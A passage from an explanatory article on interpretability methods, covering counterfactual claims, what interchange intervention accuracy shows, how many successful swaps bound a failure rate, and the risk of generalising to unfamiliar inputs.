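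- **Counterfactual:** on one prompt where the model complied, a particular change would have made it refuse. This covers that prompt, but extending it to others requires a model of how the parts interact.

Researchers can check the third kind of claim about a neural network by rerunning the same prompt with the change. But when two concepts always vary together in the data, like the countries and languages of cities in an earlier example, it is harder to know which one the change altered. Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings, one magnetised, that look and weigh the same but behave differently near a magnet.

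IIA is evidence of the second kind. It measures only how often the causal model predicted the network's output on the tested swaps, and another causal model may predict those outputs equally well.

If the alignment was fixed beforehand, the count of successful swaps supports a statistical prediction about new inputs and swaps drawn from the same distributions. If 300 random swaps all succeed, we can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such swaps fail. Ruling out a failure rate of one in a thousand with the same confidence takes about 3,000 swaps, all successful. Méloux and colleagues found the same pattern in compiled transformers of increasing size, where the number of tests needed depended on how rare the error was, not on the size of the transformer.

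No such calculation applies to different inputs, because they may involve a mechanism that the sample never tested. The experiments on rare words and new currency formats are encouraging, but they changed the surface of a task without changing its logic. Even within one task, a variable can stop working, as the position variable did in the middle of a long list. Running new swaps that take the variable's value from the unfamiliar inputs and insert it into familiar ones is therefore safer. The causal model gives the expected output, so this check is possible even when nobody knows the right answers to the unfamiliar inputs.
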